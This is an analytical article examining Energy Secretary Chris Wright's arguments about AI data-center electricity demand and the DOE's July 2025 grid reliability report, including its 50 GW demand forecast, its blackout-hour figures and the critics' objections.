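# Chris Wright on Electricity Demand from AI Data Centers and the Capacity of the US Grid

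## What Wright says about AI and the electricity supply

Chris Wright has been the United States Secretary of Energy since February 2025. He argues that the country has nearly everything it needs to lead the world in artificial intelligence, and that only a failure to build enough power plants could make it lose that lead. In July 2025 his department forecast that data centers, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models, would add 50 gigawatts of demand to the US grid by 2030, and it warned of a hundredfold rise in the risk of blackouts. Wright has since used this argument to defend emergency orders that keep old coal plants running.

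Before taking the post, he was founder and chief executive of Liberty Energy, which provides fracking services to oil and gas producers. He had also sat on the board of Oklo, a nuclear startup, and led Liberty's investment in the geothermal company Fervo Energy, according to the introduction to Heatmap's *Transcript* (2026) of an interview with him.

### Power, peaks and who runs the grid

A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts. It measures power, the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a customer uses it. Energy is power multiplied by time, so one GW sustained for an hour is one gigawatt-hour. Much of the dispute over wind and solar is about this difference, because a wind farm can produce a lot of energy over a year but very little power when demand is highest.

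Peak demand is the highest rate at which customers draw power in a given period. Grids store little electricity, so supply has to match demand at every moment, and the system has to be large enough for the hour of highest demand even if much of it is idle the rest of the year. A region has resource adequacy when its generation and imports can meet demand in nearly every hour. Firm capacity is generation that can run when needed in any weather, such as coal, gas and nuclear plants. People disagree about whether batteries count as firm capacity.

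No single body plans the US electricity supply. In much of the country, regional grid operators balance supply and demand. The largest, PJM, serves 65 million people in Washington, D.C. and all or parts of 13 states. Asim Haque (2025), in *Testimony of Asim Z. Haque*, compared PJM's work to air traffic control. PJM directs the flow of power over high-voltage lines it doesn't own, plans new lines, runs the markets and handles developers' requests to connect new plants. It also buys capacity in auctions designed to cover peak demand three years later. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates PJM, and the reliability body NERC sets requirements that PJM must meet. Some states still leave supply to a single regulated utility. The Energy Secretary has little direct say in any of this, but can order plants to run in an emergency under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, a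 power Haque described as a last resort.

### The argument

Wright started from national security when he made his case in September 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With U.S. Secretary of Energy Chris Wright* (2025). He called AI "Manhattan Project 2", after the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War while Germany pursued its own. He argued that the world would look very different if Germany had built the bomb first, and that the United States would become a secondary nation if China pulled meaningfully ahead in AI.

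Wright says the United States already has the companies, technology, scientists and private capital it needs for the AI race, and that "the only thing that'll prevent us from leading in AI" is a failure to build the generating capacity. Texas Scorecard's *US Energy Secretary* reported that he told the Global Energy Forum that oil and gas production had risen over the past twenty years while electricity production had barely grown. The electricity industry would now have to grow quickly.

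This argument by elimination works only if Wright rules out every other possible bottleneck. He does not discuss some of them, such as the supply of advanced chips, so "the only thing" is an assertion. There is more support for the weaker claim that electricity is a serious bottleneck. In a fact sheet on its July report, the Department of Energy (2025) said that a data center takes 18 months to build, and that adding the generation to serve it takes more than three times as long. Haque, too, told Congress that PJM's supply was not keeping pace with demand. But he also said that about 50 GW of projects had already cleared PJM's connection process and were not moving quickly to construction, which he blamed on financing, supply chains and trouble with permits and sites.

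### From minus 78 to plus 100

At the Council, Wright said he had inherited plans to close 100 GW of mostly coal and gas plants, about a tenth of US capacity, over five years and to build 22 GW, a net loss of 78 GW. He said the country must instead add at least 100 GW of firm capacity to stay ahead of China in AI. The difference between a loss of 78 GW and a gain of 100 GW is 178 GW, which is more than the highest demand PJM has ever served.

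The 22 GW of planned capacity covers only firm plants, so "minus 78" describes only the firm part of the fleet. The sum leaves out solar farms, wind farms and batteries. Michael Goggin of the consultancy Grid Strategies told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Michael Goggin* (2026) that these make up 92% of the capacity seeking a connection. Developers will never build many of those projects, since they have often filed several speculative requests in order to build one.

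Wright tied the whole 100 GW to the race with China, but his own Department of Energy attributed only half of it to data centers. The rest comes from other growth in demand, which the country would have to meet even without new data centers.

### Only the peak counts

Wright deliberately leaves out wind and solar because he judges power sources by the capacity they provide at times of peak demand. "That's all that matters," he said in an interview published in December 2025 by TIME's Andrew Chow, *Why Trump's Energy Secretary Wants Data Centers to Cover the U.S.* By his reasoning, when the wind blows hard in Iowa in the middle of the night, other plants turn down a little, but the grid can serve no more customers at peak demand than it could before. The region still needs the same coal, gas and nuclear plants to meet that peak, so its customers pay for two systems.

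There is a sound idea in this, and grid operators already use it. PJM rates each kind of plant by how much it can be expected to contribute when supply is tight. Haque told Congress that renewables do not replace conventional plants "1 for 1", and that it takes several megawatts of renewables to replace one megawatt of conventional capacity. PJM (2025) reported in its outlook for the following winter that about 4.8 GW of new plant, most of it solar, added only about 1 GW of usable winter capacity. At that ratio, it would take about 480 GW of similar projects to supply 100 GW at a winter peak.

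But Wright goes further than the grid operators do by counting that one fifth as zero. He told the Council that wind and solar provide no real value if they are absent at the peak, and then treated them as absent. PJM gives them partial credit. It also discounts the plants Wright prefers, because cold weather tends to knock out many gas plants at once. Goggin reports that PJM credits a simple gas turbine with 67% of its stated capacity and a more efficient combined-cycle gas plant with 78%, against 60% for offshore wind. Using offshore wind makes renewables look better in this comparison than solar would, because solar does poorly in winter. Still, a fair version of Wright's calculation would discount every kind of plant, including gas and coal, by its own rating.

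### The Inauguration Day example

His favorite example comes from PJM. Inauguration Day in 2025 was very cold, he told the Council, and at peak demand PJM got less than 3% of its electricity from wind, solar and batteries. Coal, gas and nuclear supplied more than 80%, and even oil supplied 4%.

Wright has the wrong day. According to PJM's *Winter 2024/25 Weather Normalized RTO Coincident Peaks (MW)* (2025), demand that winter peaked on January 22, two days after the inauguration, at 143,336 megawatts in the hour that ended at 9 a.m. Inauguration Day ranked fourth, reaching 132,620 megawatts in the evening. The error matters little because both days fell in the same cold spell and both hours were bad for solar. The Inauguration Day peak came after dark, and the January 22 peak came soon after sunrise.

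A share below 3% at the peak hour is plausible, since Jim Willis, in *PJM Grid Sees Biggest Demand EVER, NatGas & Coal Saved the Day*, put wind and solar at 4.46% of PJM's output over the whole of January 22. However, PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2025), a review of the cold spell, reports that PJM ordered about 2,700 megawatts of wind power in northern Illinois offline because of limits on the transmission network. The review gives no hour for the order. If it was in force at the peak, it removed nearly two percentage points of supply, and the low figure partly reflects those limits rather than a lack of wind.

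Wright also treats the burning of oil as a sign of emergency. Yet PJM judged that it had enough reserves to serve both its record winter demand and its exports, and it never had to go beyond advisories and alerts. Oil can also be cheaper than gas. Gas at eastern trading hubs averaged about $35 per million British thermal units over the long weekend before the peak, and some trades topped $100. Goggin notes that many generators switched to oil to save money when gas prices spiked again during Storm Fern in January 2026.

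A bigger weakness of the example is that it covers only PJM, which is not a windy region. *Solar and Wind Thrive During Frigid Blast*, by the environmental group NRDC, reports that during the same cold spell wind supplied 10 to 20% of generation at the daily peaks in MISO, the grid that runs from the Dakotas down to Louisiana. It also reports that in SPP, on the Great Plains, wind met about 20% of peak demand on January 20 and 21 and 45% on January 22. Goggin's figures for Fern are similar, with wind and solar together supplying 15 to 27% of generation at the peaks in SPP, MISO and Texas. For the same storm, EPRINC, an energy research foundation, found a combined share of about 10% at the peak across the three regions it examined.

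These numbers also give Wright's argument a little support. In Texas the contribution rose from 11,400 megawatts at one day's peak to 18,200 at the next, and a planner can rely only on something near the lower figure. But the numbers do not support a national rule based on one morning in PJM.

### Batteries, and power outside the peak

If batteries can store midday solar power or overnight wind power for use at peak demand, the rule is much weaker. Wright answers that all the batteries in the United States, including those in electric cars, could store five minutes of the grid's output, while a severe cold front lasts three or four days. He was still using the five-minute figure in September 2026, according to Luca Pedretti's *Energy Pod Log #5* (2026), a listener's notes on the Heatmap interview.

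The figure looks too low. US power plants produce roughly 490 gigawatts on average, so five minutes of their output is about 40 gigawatt-hours. About 600,000 electric cars with ordinary 70-kilowatt-hour batteries would hold that much, and Americans own several million. The test is also odd, as Pedretti remarks, because grid batteries are used to fill the gap between supply and demand for a few hours, not to run the whole country. Batteries supplied Texas with 3,800 megawatts at peak times during the cold of January 2025, according to a report by FERC and NERC staff covered by Utility Dive. Rob Gramlich (2025) told the Senate in *Questions for the Record Submitted to Mr. Rob Gramlich* that Texas and California very often meet most of their summer peak demand with renewables and storage.

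Wright's argument is stronger for long freezes, when there may be little spare power overnight to recharge batteries that ran down in the evening. His example was Storm Uri, which hit Texas in 2021 and, by his count, killed 200 people. Uri is an awkward example for an advocate of gas, because Goggin, citing the federal inquiry, attributes 55% of the unplanned outages to gas plants.

Wright said of power that arrives outside the peak, "It's just an extra cost," at a press conference in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Energy Secretary Chris Wright pushes back on utilities' call for more wind*. The day before, Drew Maloney, the head of the main trade group for investor-owned utilities, had told the paper that the industry needed as much electricity as it could get, whatever the source. The two men were talking about different things. Wind power at 2 a.m. doesn't help meet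 demand in the year's peak hour, but it does save fuel that a gas plant would otherwise burn, and a data center that runs all night needs electricity then too. Whether the saving justifies the cost of the wind farm depends on gas and turbine prices, so the peak-demand rule can't settle the question.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Wright did not use the rule at first. In March 2025 he spoke at CERAWeek, an annual energy conference in Houston. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Delivers Keynote Remarks at CERAWeek 2025* (2025), the text his department published, contains no gigawatt figure for AI. He described AI as an energy-intensive manufacturing industry that turns electricity into intelligence, and reasoned that demand for energy will be unlimited because demand for intelligence is. Electricity prices had risen more than 20% in four years while demand grew by only about 2%, and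 he feared what rapid growth in demand would do to them. He was already claiming that talent and leading companies count for nothing without energy. The Manhattan Project comparison followed in an April statement quoted in Bloomberg's *US Energy Chief Plans to Use Federal Land to Build Data Centers*.

By the autumn, Wright was talking mainly about capacity, a different problem from the one he described in Houston. If more energy always yields more intelligence, then a cheap megawatt-hour at 2 a.m. is worth having, and Wright has not reconciled this with calling it an extra cost.

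Wright adjusted his position again in the TIME interview, when Chow asked whether the AI race had drastically increased the need for energy production. He agreed that AI was adding to US demand for electricity, but said its effect on global energy demand was "not a lot". This is compatible with the sum he gave the Council, because world energy use includes the fuel in every car, furnace and steel mill, and a load that is a tiny share of that total can still strain one country's grid on a cold morning. His answer is much harder to reconcile with the unlimited demand of the Houston speech.

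He also told TIME that gas would be the fastest source to grow, that new conventional nuclear plants were years from delivering power, and that solar would keep developing but would probably not supply much of the new capacity for AI. He said much the same to Heatmap at New York Climate Week in September 2026. Pedretti summarizes his position as gas for the "superpower," new nuclear as the hedge, and a limited future for solar and batteries. Pedretti found him very vague on how electricity markets should pay for power in the hours when people need it most.

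## How much electricity data centers are expected to need

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Resource Adequacy Report* (2025), the July report behind the blackout warning, forecasts 50 GW for data centers and another 51 GW for all other customers.

### Where the 50 GW comes from

The department compared eight projections of data-center demand from four organizations and took a figure from the middle, rather than building its own forecast. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory starts from shipments of computing equipment and estimates how much power the machines will draw. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) combines public data, past trends and expert opinion. McKinsey & Company also looks at announced projects and investment, while S&P Global considers whether the grid and the permitting system can keep up. The projections ranged from 33 GW in Berkeley's low case to 109 GW in S&P's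 forecast.

The department called 50 GW a midpoint, but it is the median. The midpoint of the range is 71 GW. The median is a sensible choice because S&P's very high forecast doesn't inflate it. The sample is less sensible, because four of the eight projections are EPRI scenarios and Berkeley's projections stop at 2028.

The department divided the 50 GW among regions using S&P's growth forecasts for each state. It assigned about 15 GW to PJM, 8 GW to Texas and 6 GW to MISO, and none to New England or New York.

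The department also wrote that its figure of 50 GW agrees with the central projections of Berkeley and EPRI. That is fair for Berkeley, since 50 GW is halfway between Berkeley's low case and its high case of 68 GW. But the department's own chart shows 50 GW as EPRI's high case and 38 GW as its medium case, so the claim is wrong for EPRI.

EPRI's original numbers raise a more serious doubt. In EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024), the paper that the department cites, the scenarios are in terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy per year. A terawatt-hour is a thousand gigawatt-hours, and one GW running all year comes to 8.76 TWh. Data centers used about 152 TWh in 2023 by EPRI's estimate. Converting the scenarios to average load gives these figures:

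| EPRI scenario | Total use in 2030 (TWh) | Total in 2030 (average GW) | Growth from 2023 (average GW) | "Addition" in the department's chart (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 196 | 22 | 5 | 35 |
| Moderate | 214 | 24 | 7 | 38 |
| High | 296 | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Higher | 404 | 46 | 29 | 66 |

In every row, the department's "addition" is larger than the power EPRI expected all data centers, existing and new, to use in 2030.

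The department does not show how it converted EPRI's figures. If data centers had a load factor (average load divided by peak load) of about two-thirds, EPRI's totals would convert to peak loads within about 3 GW of the department's bars. The department may therefore have converted EPRI's totals to peaks and labelled them as growth. With the same conversion, EPRI's actual growth figures would be about 8 to 43 GW, and the department's 50 GW would exceed even the fastest scenario.

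### Double counting, and a missing 13 GW

The department may also have counted some data centers twice. For customers other than data centers, it started from demand data that NERC had gathered, then added the 50 GW for data centers. But utilities had already begun to include planned data centers in the forecasts they send to NERC.

The Department of Energy acknowledged that it was "difficult to determine" how much data-center load NERC's forecast already included, and noted that the forecast had risen by more than 50 GW in one year. It therefore assumed that data centers used 166 TWh in 2023. This assumption sets a starting level but does not remove future data centers from the utilities' forecasts.

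Still, the overlap is probably not large, because 51 GW leaves little room for many data centers. It amounts to growth of only 1.1% a year, and the department adjusted it with a federal energy forecast from 2022, before most of the AI boom. It is also lower than utilities now expect. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a review of utility forecasts for the consultancy Grid Strategies, attributes about 70 GW of peak growth between 2025 and 2030 to factories, oil and gas, and other uses apart from data centers.

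The department projects that national peak demand will rise from 774 GW to 889 GW, an increase of 115 GW. Other growth accounts for about 51 GW of that, which leaves about 63 GW for data centers. It is also unclear why this is higher than the 50 GW figure for data centers.

The most likely reason is that 50 GW is an average and 63 GW is a peak. The department describes the projections at one point as "average load." Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, reported a load factor (average load divided by peak load) of 82% for large data centers in 2024, and the utility Duke Energy plans for 80%, according to Wilson and colleagues. At 80%, an average of 50 GW means a peak of 62.5 GW. However, the department's regional figures imply a national total of about 50 GW at the peak too, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

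If 50 GW is the average load, it amounts to 438 TWh over a year, more than two and a half times the 166 TWh that the department assumed for all US data centers in 2023. It is also about a tenth of the 4,135 TWh that all US customers will buy in 2026, according to a federal forecast reported in *US Electricity Demand to Hit Record 4,135 BkWh in 2026* (Fazal, 2026).

### What the critics said

Most critics objected more to the department's assumptions about power plants than to its assumptions about demand. GridLab, which analyzes power grids, contrasted the department's 15% growth with the 6% in a high-growth case from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the department's statistics arm. GridLab called the 15% very aggressive but "not necessarily unreasonable," because it came from grid operators and utilities.

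That concession is partly mistaken, since the data-center half came from consultants and research institutes. The 6% has held up less well. According to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year*, EIA now expects US electricity use to rise 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, which together would make up almost two-thirds of the 6%.

Brendan Pierpont, who directs electricity modeling at the think tank Energy Innovation, told St. John that the combined 101 GW was at the high end of expectations. St. John added in *Critics fear Trump will use flawed DOE report to push pro-coal agenda* that many of the largest estimates of AI's energy needs rest on speculative activity by developers in a few states, such as Virginia and Texas. Wilson Ricks, an energy modeler at Princeton, told St. John that the department seemed to have designed its scenarios around worst cases, but also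 that the grid faces real reliability risks.

Past efficiency gains are a reason to doubt steep forecasts. US data centers used about the same amount of electricity in 2017 as in 2010, even though they did far more computing, because equipment became more efficient and companies moved work from small server rooms to large cloud facilities. EPRI found that those gains have slowed since about 2018, and judged in *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) that efficiency may not fully offset the growth of AI in the near term. It also estimated that AI accounts for only 15 to 25% of the electricity that data centers use today, so a forecast of data center demand is not a forecast of AI demand alone.

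### Why developers ask for more than they will use

A developer who wants power quickly may ask several utilities to serve the same project and then build where a connection is available first. Each utility receives a real request, so the total counts one data center several times. Land developers also file requests for sites that have no tenant. For these reasons, EPRI's *Powering Data Centers* (2024) treats forecasts built on applications as upper bounds.

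Even a data center that gets built usually draws less than its stated capacity. Data centers in Dominion's territory had about 5 GW of capacity in 2023, but their highest metered demand was about 3.1 GW. New sites also take several years to fill with equipment.

The supply of chips also limits demand, because a data center without processors needs very little power. Wilson and colleagues found that utilities were forecasting about 90 GW of data-center growth by 2030. The investment bank TD Cowen had used expected chip shipments to project 65 GW of new demand, so Wilson and colleagues concluded that the utilities' forecasts were probably about 25 GW too high.

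Some of the remaining demand won't reach the grid. Only 9% of the planned data centers tracked by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie include their own power plants, but those projects make up a third of the capacity.

These objections are weaker against the department's 50 GW than against the utilities' 90 GW, because the department did not add up applications and Berkeley's method starts from equipment shipments. But the department did not subtract data centers that will generate their own power, which would make its figure too high as a measure of what the grid must supply.

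### Data centers that can cut back

All of these forecasts assume that a data center needs its power at every hour. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) asked how much new load the existing system could take if the new customers could cut their use when the grid was strained.

The study uses hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid regions that cover 95% of US peak load. It assumes that planners in each region had enough supply to meet demand up to the highest summer and winter peaks. It then adds the same amount of new load to every hour, and reduces that load by the excess whenever the total goes above the seasonal peak. Finally, it solves for the amount of new load that would lose a chosen share of its maximum yearly energy to these cuts.

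If new customers gave up 0.25% of their energy each year, the grid could take on 76 GW of new demand. That rises to 98 GW at 0.5% and 126 GW at 1%. A loss of 0.25% equals about 22 hours a year of complete shutdown, but most cuts would be partial, so they would be spread over about 85 hours. They would be spread over 177 hours at 0.5% and 366 hours at 1%. The average cut at the 0.25% level would last 1.7 hours, and new customers would keep at least half their power in nearly 90% of the affected hours.

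The study found room in PJM for 13.3 GW at the 0.25% level and 17.8 GW at the 0.5% level. The department assigned PJM 15 GW of data centers, which falls between those two figures. GridLab criticized the department for leaving out this kind of flexibility.

Norris and colleagues did not model limits on power lines or how quickly plants can start, and they warned against concluding that the country needs no new peaking plants. The spare capacity they found also lies below past peaks in demand. If factories and homes use more power, as the department expects, they will take up some of it, and plant closures would shrink it further.

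It is also unclear whether data centers would agree to cut back. They could run on-site generators, move work to another site or delay it. Training an AI model can often wait a few hours, but answering users' requests cannot. An EPRI estimate cited in the study puts those requests at about 60% of a model's yearly energy use and training at 30%. On-site generators may therefore matter more than scheduling.

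### Newer forecasts and measured demand

Forecasts have risen sharply since the department chose its figure. According to Wilson and colleagues, utilities' combined forecast of five-year growth in peak demand rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 166 GW in 2025. Subtracting their 25 GW correction leaves 141 GW, still well above the 115 GW in the department's model.

EPRI changed its method for its 2026 update, *Powering Intelligence*, in which Blanford, Wilson and colleagues worked from individual projects under construction or in planning. They project that data centers will use 380 to 790 TWh in 2030, up from 177 to 192 TWh in 2024. The range is nearly double the one in the 2024 paper that the department cited. In the low scenario, developers finish most of what is under construction and a quarter of the projects in advanced planning. In the medium scenario, they finish everything under construction,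 three-quarters of the advanced projects and a tenth of the early ones. Data centers then use 13% of US electricity.

EPRI's new range is equivalent to growth of roughly 22 to 69 GW in average load, with the medium scenario near 45 GW. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* projects that data center use will rise from 366 TWh in 2025 to 728 TWh in 2030, an increase of about 41 GW in average load. S&P's starting level is about double EPRI's figure for the year before, so the two organizations disagree more about how much power data centers use today than about how much that use will grow.

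The research firm BloombergNEF, whose model is based on chips, has the highest of the new forecasts, at about 118 GW of total data-center demand by 2030 (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). Subtracting the 35 to 44 GW of computing capacity that EPRI counted in 2024 would leave growth of at least 74 GW, though the two measures may not match exactly.

The department's method was poor, but its 50 GW no longer looks high compared with these later forecasts. As an average load, it is slightly above EPRI's medium scenario and S&P's forecast. As a peak load, it is below TD Cowen's 65 GW and far below what the utilities and BloombergNEF expect.

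To add 50 GW of average load between 2024 and 2030, data centers would have to add more than 8 GW every year. EIA expects demand from all US customers combined to grow by 2%, or about 9 GW, in 2026. Utilities' forecasts imply growth of 5.7% a year, while EPRI expects total US load to grow by 2 to 3.6% a year, depending on the data-center scenario. EIA's figures for 2026 and 2027 are near the bottom of EPRI's range.

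Much of the growth could still come late in the decade. Wilson and colleagues counted 16 data centers of about a gigawatt or more due to open in 2026 and 2027, with a combined demand of nearly 30 GW. Large projects are often delayed, and NERC has warned that connection delays make demand harder to forecast, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*.

Some places have already seen growth that the national average also obscures. Data centers use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and EPRI expects their share to reach roughly 40 to 60% by 2030. PJM expects its largest increase in summer peak over the same period to be in Dominion's zone, according to Certrec's *Commercial Electricity Sales Have Soared in Virginia, Driven by Data Centers*. In Texas, S&P Global (2026) projected that data-center demand, about 2.2 GW in 2025, would nearly double to 4 GW the next year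 and might double again by 2030. *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that the state's average weekly peaks stayed above the 2023 record for six weeks in the summer of 2026.

Supply may limit how much of the forecast demand materializes. The consultancy ICF sees no spare capacity in PJM or Texas for growth after 2027, according to *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030* (Howland, 2026). *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) reported that another firm, Ascend Analytics, expects more than 80% of the large new loads seeking a connection in Texas to lack matching generation by 2030. Unless those customers bring their own power plants, many will have to wait, and grid demand will be lower than developers have requested.

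## How the July 2025 report arrives at a hundredfold rise in blackout risk

The department put its demand forecast into a computer model of the grid, along with lists of the power plants that would close and open by 2030. In the model, the number of hours a year in which some part of the country runs short of electricity rises about a hundredfold, from 8.1 to 817.7.

The study began with Executive Order 14262, which President Trump signed on April 8, 2025. The order gave the department 30 days to develop a uniform method for finding regions with too little spare capacity. The department was then to use the method to identify plants that must stay open. Caitlin Marquis of Advanced Energy United, a clean-energy trade group, complained to Utility Dive that the public had no chance to comment on it.

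### How the model works

The U.S. Department of Energy adapted a model that NERC had built to study how much power regions could send each other. The model divides the 48 contiguous states into 23 zones and assumes that power moves freely within each one. It then compares supply with demand in every hour of 12 weather years, using simulated weather for 2007 to 2013 and historical records for 2019 to 2023. It therefore tests the 2030 grid against a repeat of Storm Uri and of Storm Elliott, which hit the eastern states in December 2022.

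When a zone's spare capacity falls to 10% of demand, it starts to import from neighbors that have power to spare. Batteries can run at full output for four hours before recharging. As a last step, customers who have agreed to cut their use do so for up to three hours. If the zone still cannot keep a reserve of 3% or 6% of demand, depending on the scenario, the model records a shortfall. In some of these hours, the plants could still meet demand, but without enough margin for a breakdown or a bad forecast.

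The department's July 2025 report counts whatever wind and solar would have produced in each hour. This method is better than Wright's peak-only rule, and the report urges planners to "move beyond exclusively analyzing peak load time periods."

The model tests fossil plants less strictly, because it uses historical breakdown rates that leave out failures in the fuel supply. Kent Chandler, a former chairman of the Kentucky Public Service Commission who is now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized the omission in the institute's *Clean energy groups challenge DOE grid reliability report*. During Winter Storm Elliott, pipeline outages and frozen coal piles stopped many plants at once. Including such failures would raise the modeled risk in every case and make old coal and gas plants look less useful in a freeze.

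### What closes and what opens

In the Plant Closures case, which produces the 817.7 hours, 104 GW of capacity shuts by 2030, including about 71 GW of coal and 25 GW of gas. For roughly half of that capacity, the retirement is confirmed, meaning the owner has begun the formal process with the grid operator. For the rest, the owner has only announced the retirement publicly. In the No Plant Closures case, every plant stays open.

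Both cases add the same 209 GW of new capacity, made up of the projects NERC considers most certain (Tier 1), such as those under construction or with signed connection agreements. The additions include 124 GW of solar (about 31 GW of it on rooftops), 32 GW of wind, 31 GW of four-hour batteries and 20 GW of gas. The department counts only 22 GW of the 209 GW as firm. With closures included, the country's total capacity grows from 1,309 to 1,415 GW, but firm capacity shrinks by 82 GW.

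### What 817 hours means

A loss-of-load hour is any hour in which the modelled system falls even slightly short of demand. The table gives yearly averages over the 12 weather years. Its last column converts the energy customers would go without into the equivalent hours of complete outage at average demand.

| Region | Today (hours) | 2030, no closures (hours) | 2030, closures (hours) | Equivalent full outage, with closures (hours) |
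|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 2.4 | 213.7 | 430.3 | 12.9 |
| SPP | 1.7 | 47.8 | 379.6 | 8.0 |
| Texas | 3.8 | 20.3 | 45.0 | 5.8 |
| MISO | 0 | 0 | 37.8 | 1.8 |
| West outside California | 0 | 0 | 17.8 | 0.3 |
| Southeast | 0.3 | 1.2 | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| California | 0 | 0 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| New York | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | under 0.1 |
| New England | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| National figure | 8.1 | 269.9 | 817.7 | 4.1 |

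The national figure of 817 hours in the closures case is far higher than any single region's, the highest of which is PJM's 430, but lower than the regional total of about 926. The department therefore appears to have counted every hour in which at least one region fell short, so that an hour with shortfalls in both PJM and Texas counts once. In the other two cases, the national figures are also slightly below the regional totals, which fits this reading.

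The other measure, normalized unserved energy, shows how severe the shortages are. It is the electricity that customers demand but don't get, as a percentage of all they demand. In the closures case it reaches 0.0465% nationally, equivalent to about four hours a year without power for the average unit of demand, compared with under three minutes today.

The department's own publicity made this less clear. In its press release, *Department of Energy Releases Report on Evaluating U.S. Grid Reliability and Security* (2025), the department said annual outage hours could rise to more than 800 and leave millions of households and businesses vulnerable. The number then appeared in headlines such as Fox Business' *Trump's Energy Department warns Americans could face 800 hours of blackouts*. Eight hundred hours is more than a month, and nobody in the model loses power for nearly that long.

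Unserved energy still rises about 93-fold, close to the rise in outage hours. Even with no closures, both measures rise more than thirtyfold, so keeping every old plant open would remove about two-thirds of the modelled risk.

But the ratio starts from a very small base. All of PJM's present shortfall comes from one weather year, the one with Elliott, and all of SPP's also comes from one year. The model also covers only shortages of generation and of transmission between zones. Local distribution lines account for 80% of customer interruptions, according to NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026). A hundredfold rise in shortages, though serious, would therefore not make all power cuts a hundred times more common.

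The report's conversion of power shortfalls into numbers of people is plainly wrong. The department assumed 17,625 people per megawatt. At that rate, today's national peak of 774 GW would serve 13.6 billion people. The regional tables don't use this conversion.

### Blackouts, or data centers that can't connect

The department did not expect grid operators to let these blackouts happen. It wrote that the unserved energy represents "the unrealizable AI and data center load growth" under its assumptions. An operator that cannot serve a new data center can refuse or delay the connection so that existing customers keep their power. On this reading, the report is better evidence for Wright's claim that electricity could hold back AI than for his warning about blackouts.

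PJM's shortfalls total 1,453,513 megawatt-hours in an average year, or an average of about 3.4 GW over 430 hours. The department assigned PJM 15 GW of new data centers. If they otherwise ran nonstop and absorbed the whole shortage, they would lose about 1.1% of their yearly energy. The Duke University study found room for a similar load with less than half that loss, but it left out plant closures. Even shutting off all the new data centers would not cover PJM's worst hour, which is short by 21 GW.

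Much of the shortfall in PJM is probably in its southern zone. The department reports a worst shortfall of 21 GW, or 43% of hourly load, but 21 GW is only about 11% of PJM's forecast peak. The 43% figure fits the southern zone, which has a peak of 51 GW and gets most of the region's new data centers. The zone's own plants could not meet that peak even with every solar panel at full output. The department notes that other parts of PJM met its standards. Both new transmission lines and new plants would help the southern zone.

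In SPP, plant retirements matter far more than AI does. The department assigned the region only 1.5 GW of data centers. When the old plants close, SPP's shortfall hours rise eightfold and its worst shortfall exceeds 13 GW.

The fact sheet *The Department Of Energy's Resource Adequacy Report Affirms The Energy Emergency* puts the need at 100 GW of new supply at peak hours. That is roughly the forecast growth in demand, before subtracting any of the 209 GW of new plants. The department's modeling produced a much smaller figure, 23 GW, for a grid without closures. To calculate it, the department added perfect capacity, hypothetical generation that never fails, until unserved energy in every region fell below 0.002% of demand, the level at which NERC considers a region at high risk. PJM and Texas needed 10.5 GW each. Real plants do fail, and at the 78% credit that PJM gives an efficient gas plant,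 meeting the same target would take almost 30 GW of gas.

The department never gives the figure for a grid that loses all 104 GW. It describes its Required Build case as including the closures, but the results make sense only if the plants stay open. MISO, for example, gets no extra capacity in that case and has no shortfalls, although it has 38 hours of shortfalls when plants close.

### The dispute over closures and additions

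GridLab objected that the department counted a closure if an owner had merely announced it, but counted a new plant only if the project was nearly certain. EIA's plant-by-plant survey showed 52 GW scheduled to retire by 2030, half the department's figure. In the report, the department defends its coal and gas closures by saying they closely match EIA's 2025 Annual Energy Outlook. That is a modelled forecast, and owners had not committed to all the closures in it. GridLab's objection looks right, especially since the administration was already pressing owners to keep plants open.

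The critics' case on additions is more mixed. Wilson Ricks of Princeton told St. John that NERC listed nearly 400 GW of likely additions by 2030, about 50 GW of them fossil-fueled. The department had left out Tier 2, the projects that are further from completion. The department told St. John that it wanted a "conservative yet realistic baseline" showing the risk if only the most certain projects are completed. EIA's survey gives this reply some support, since it lists 200 GW of additions, close to the department's 209 GW, though it leaves out rooftop panels. The two differ more clearly in the kinds of plant. EIA had 35 GW of gas and 53 GW of batteries, compared with the department's 20 GW and 31 GW.

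The department's cutoff also has the largest effect in the years that matter most. A plant due to open in 2029 would often have lacked a signed agreement in 2024, when NERC gathered the data. The department acknowledges in the report's appendix that the rule produces "minimal capacity additions beyond 2026." GridLab expected fast-track programs in PJM, MISO and SPP to deliver 43 GW of gas and batteries by 2030, compared with 13.5 GW in the report for those regions. Marquis noted that the department had even left out an 800-megawatt nuclear plant in Michigan that was due to restart within months. The department told St. John that future updates might use broader assumptions and that regional planners would still do their own detailed studies.

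GridLab also counts batteries as firm, which would bring EIA's total of firm additions to 88 GW. The model already simulates how batteries operate, so relabelling them would not change the 817.7 hours, but adding the 22 GW of batteries that the department missed would change that figure.

Some of the data were already out of date. According to Utility Dive, NERC announced in June 2025 that MISO had submitted mismatched figures for the 2024 assessment, which overstated the region's near-term risk. NERC still expected high risk there from 2028. The department mentioned the revision in a footnote but kept the older figures.

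Chandler's main complaint in R Street Institute's *Clean Energy Groups Seek Rehearing on DOE Resource Adequacy Report* is that the department's study does not run several scenarios and rank how likely they are, as most studies of this kind do. The department says it chose fixed assumptions for transparency and to reproduce past weather in detail. Those are fair reasons, but they leave readers unable to tell how likely the hundredfold rise is. Chandler called the assumptions "near-extreme" and the result an interesting scenario, but he did not think it could justify keeping every plant open at any cost.

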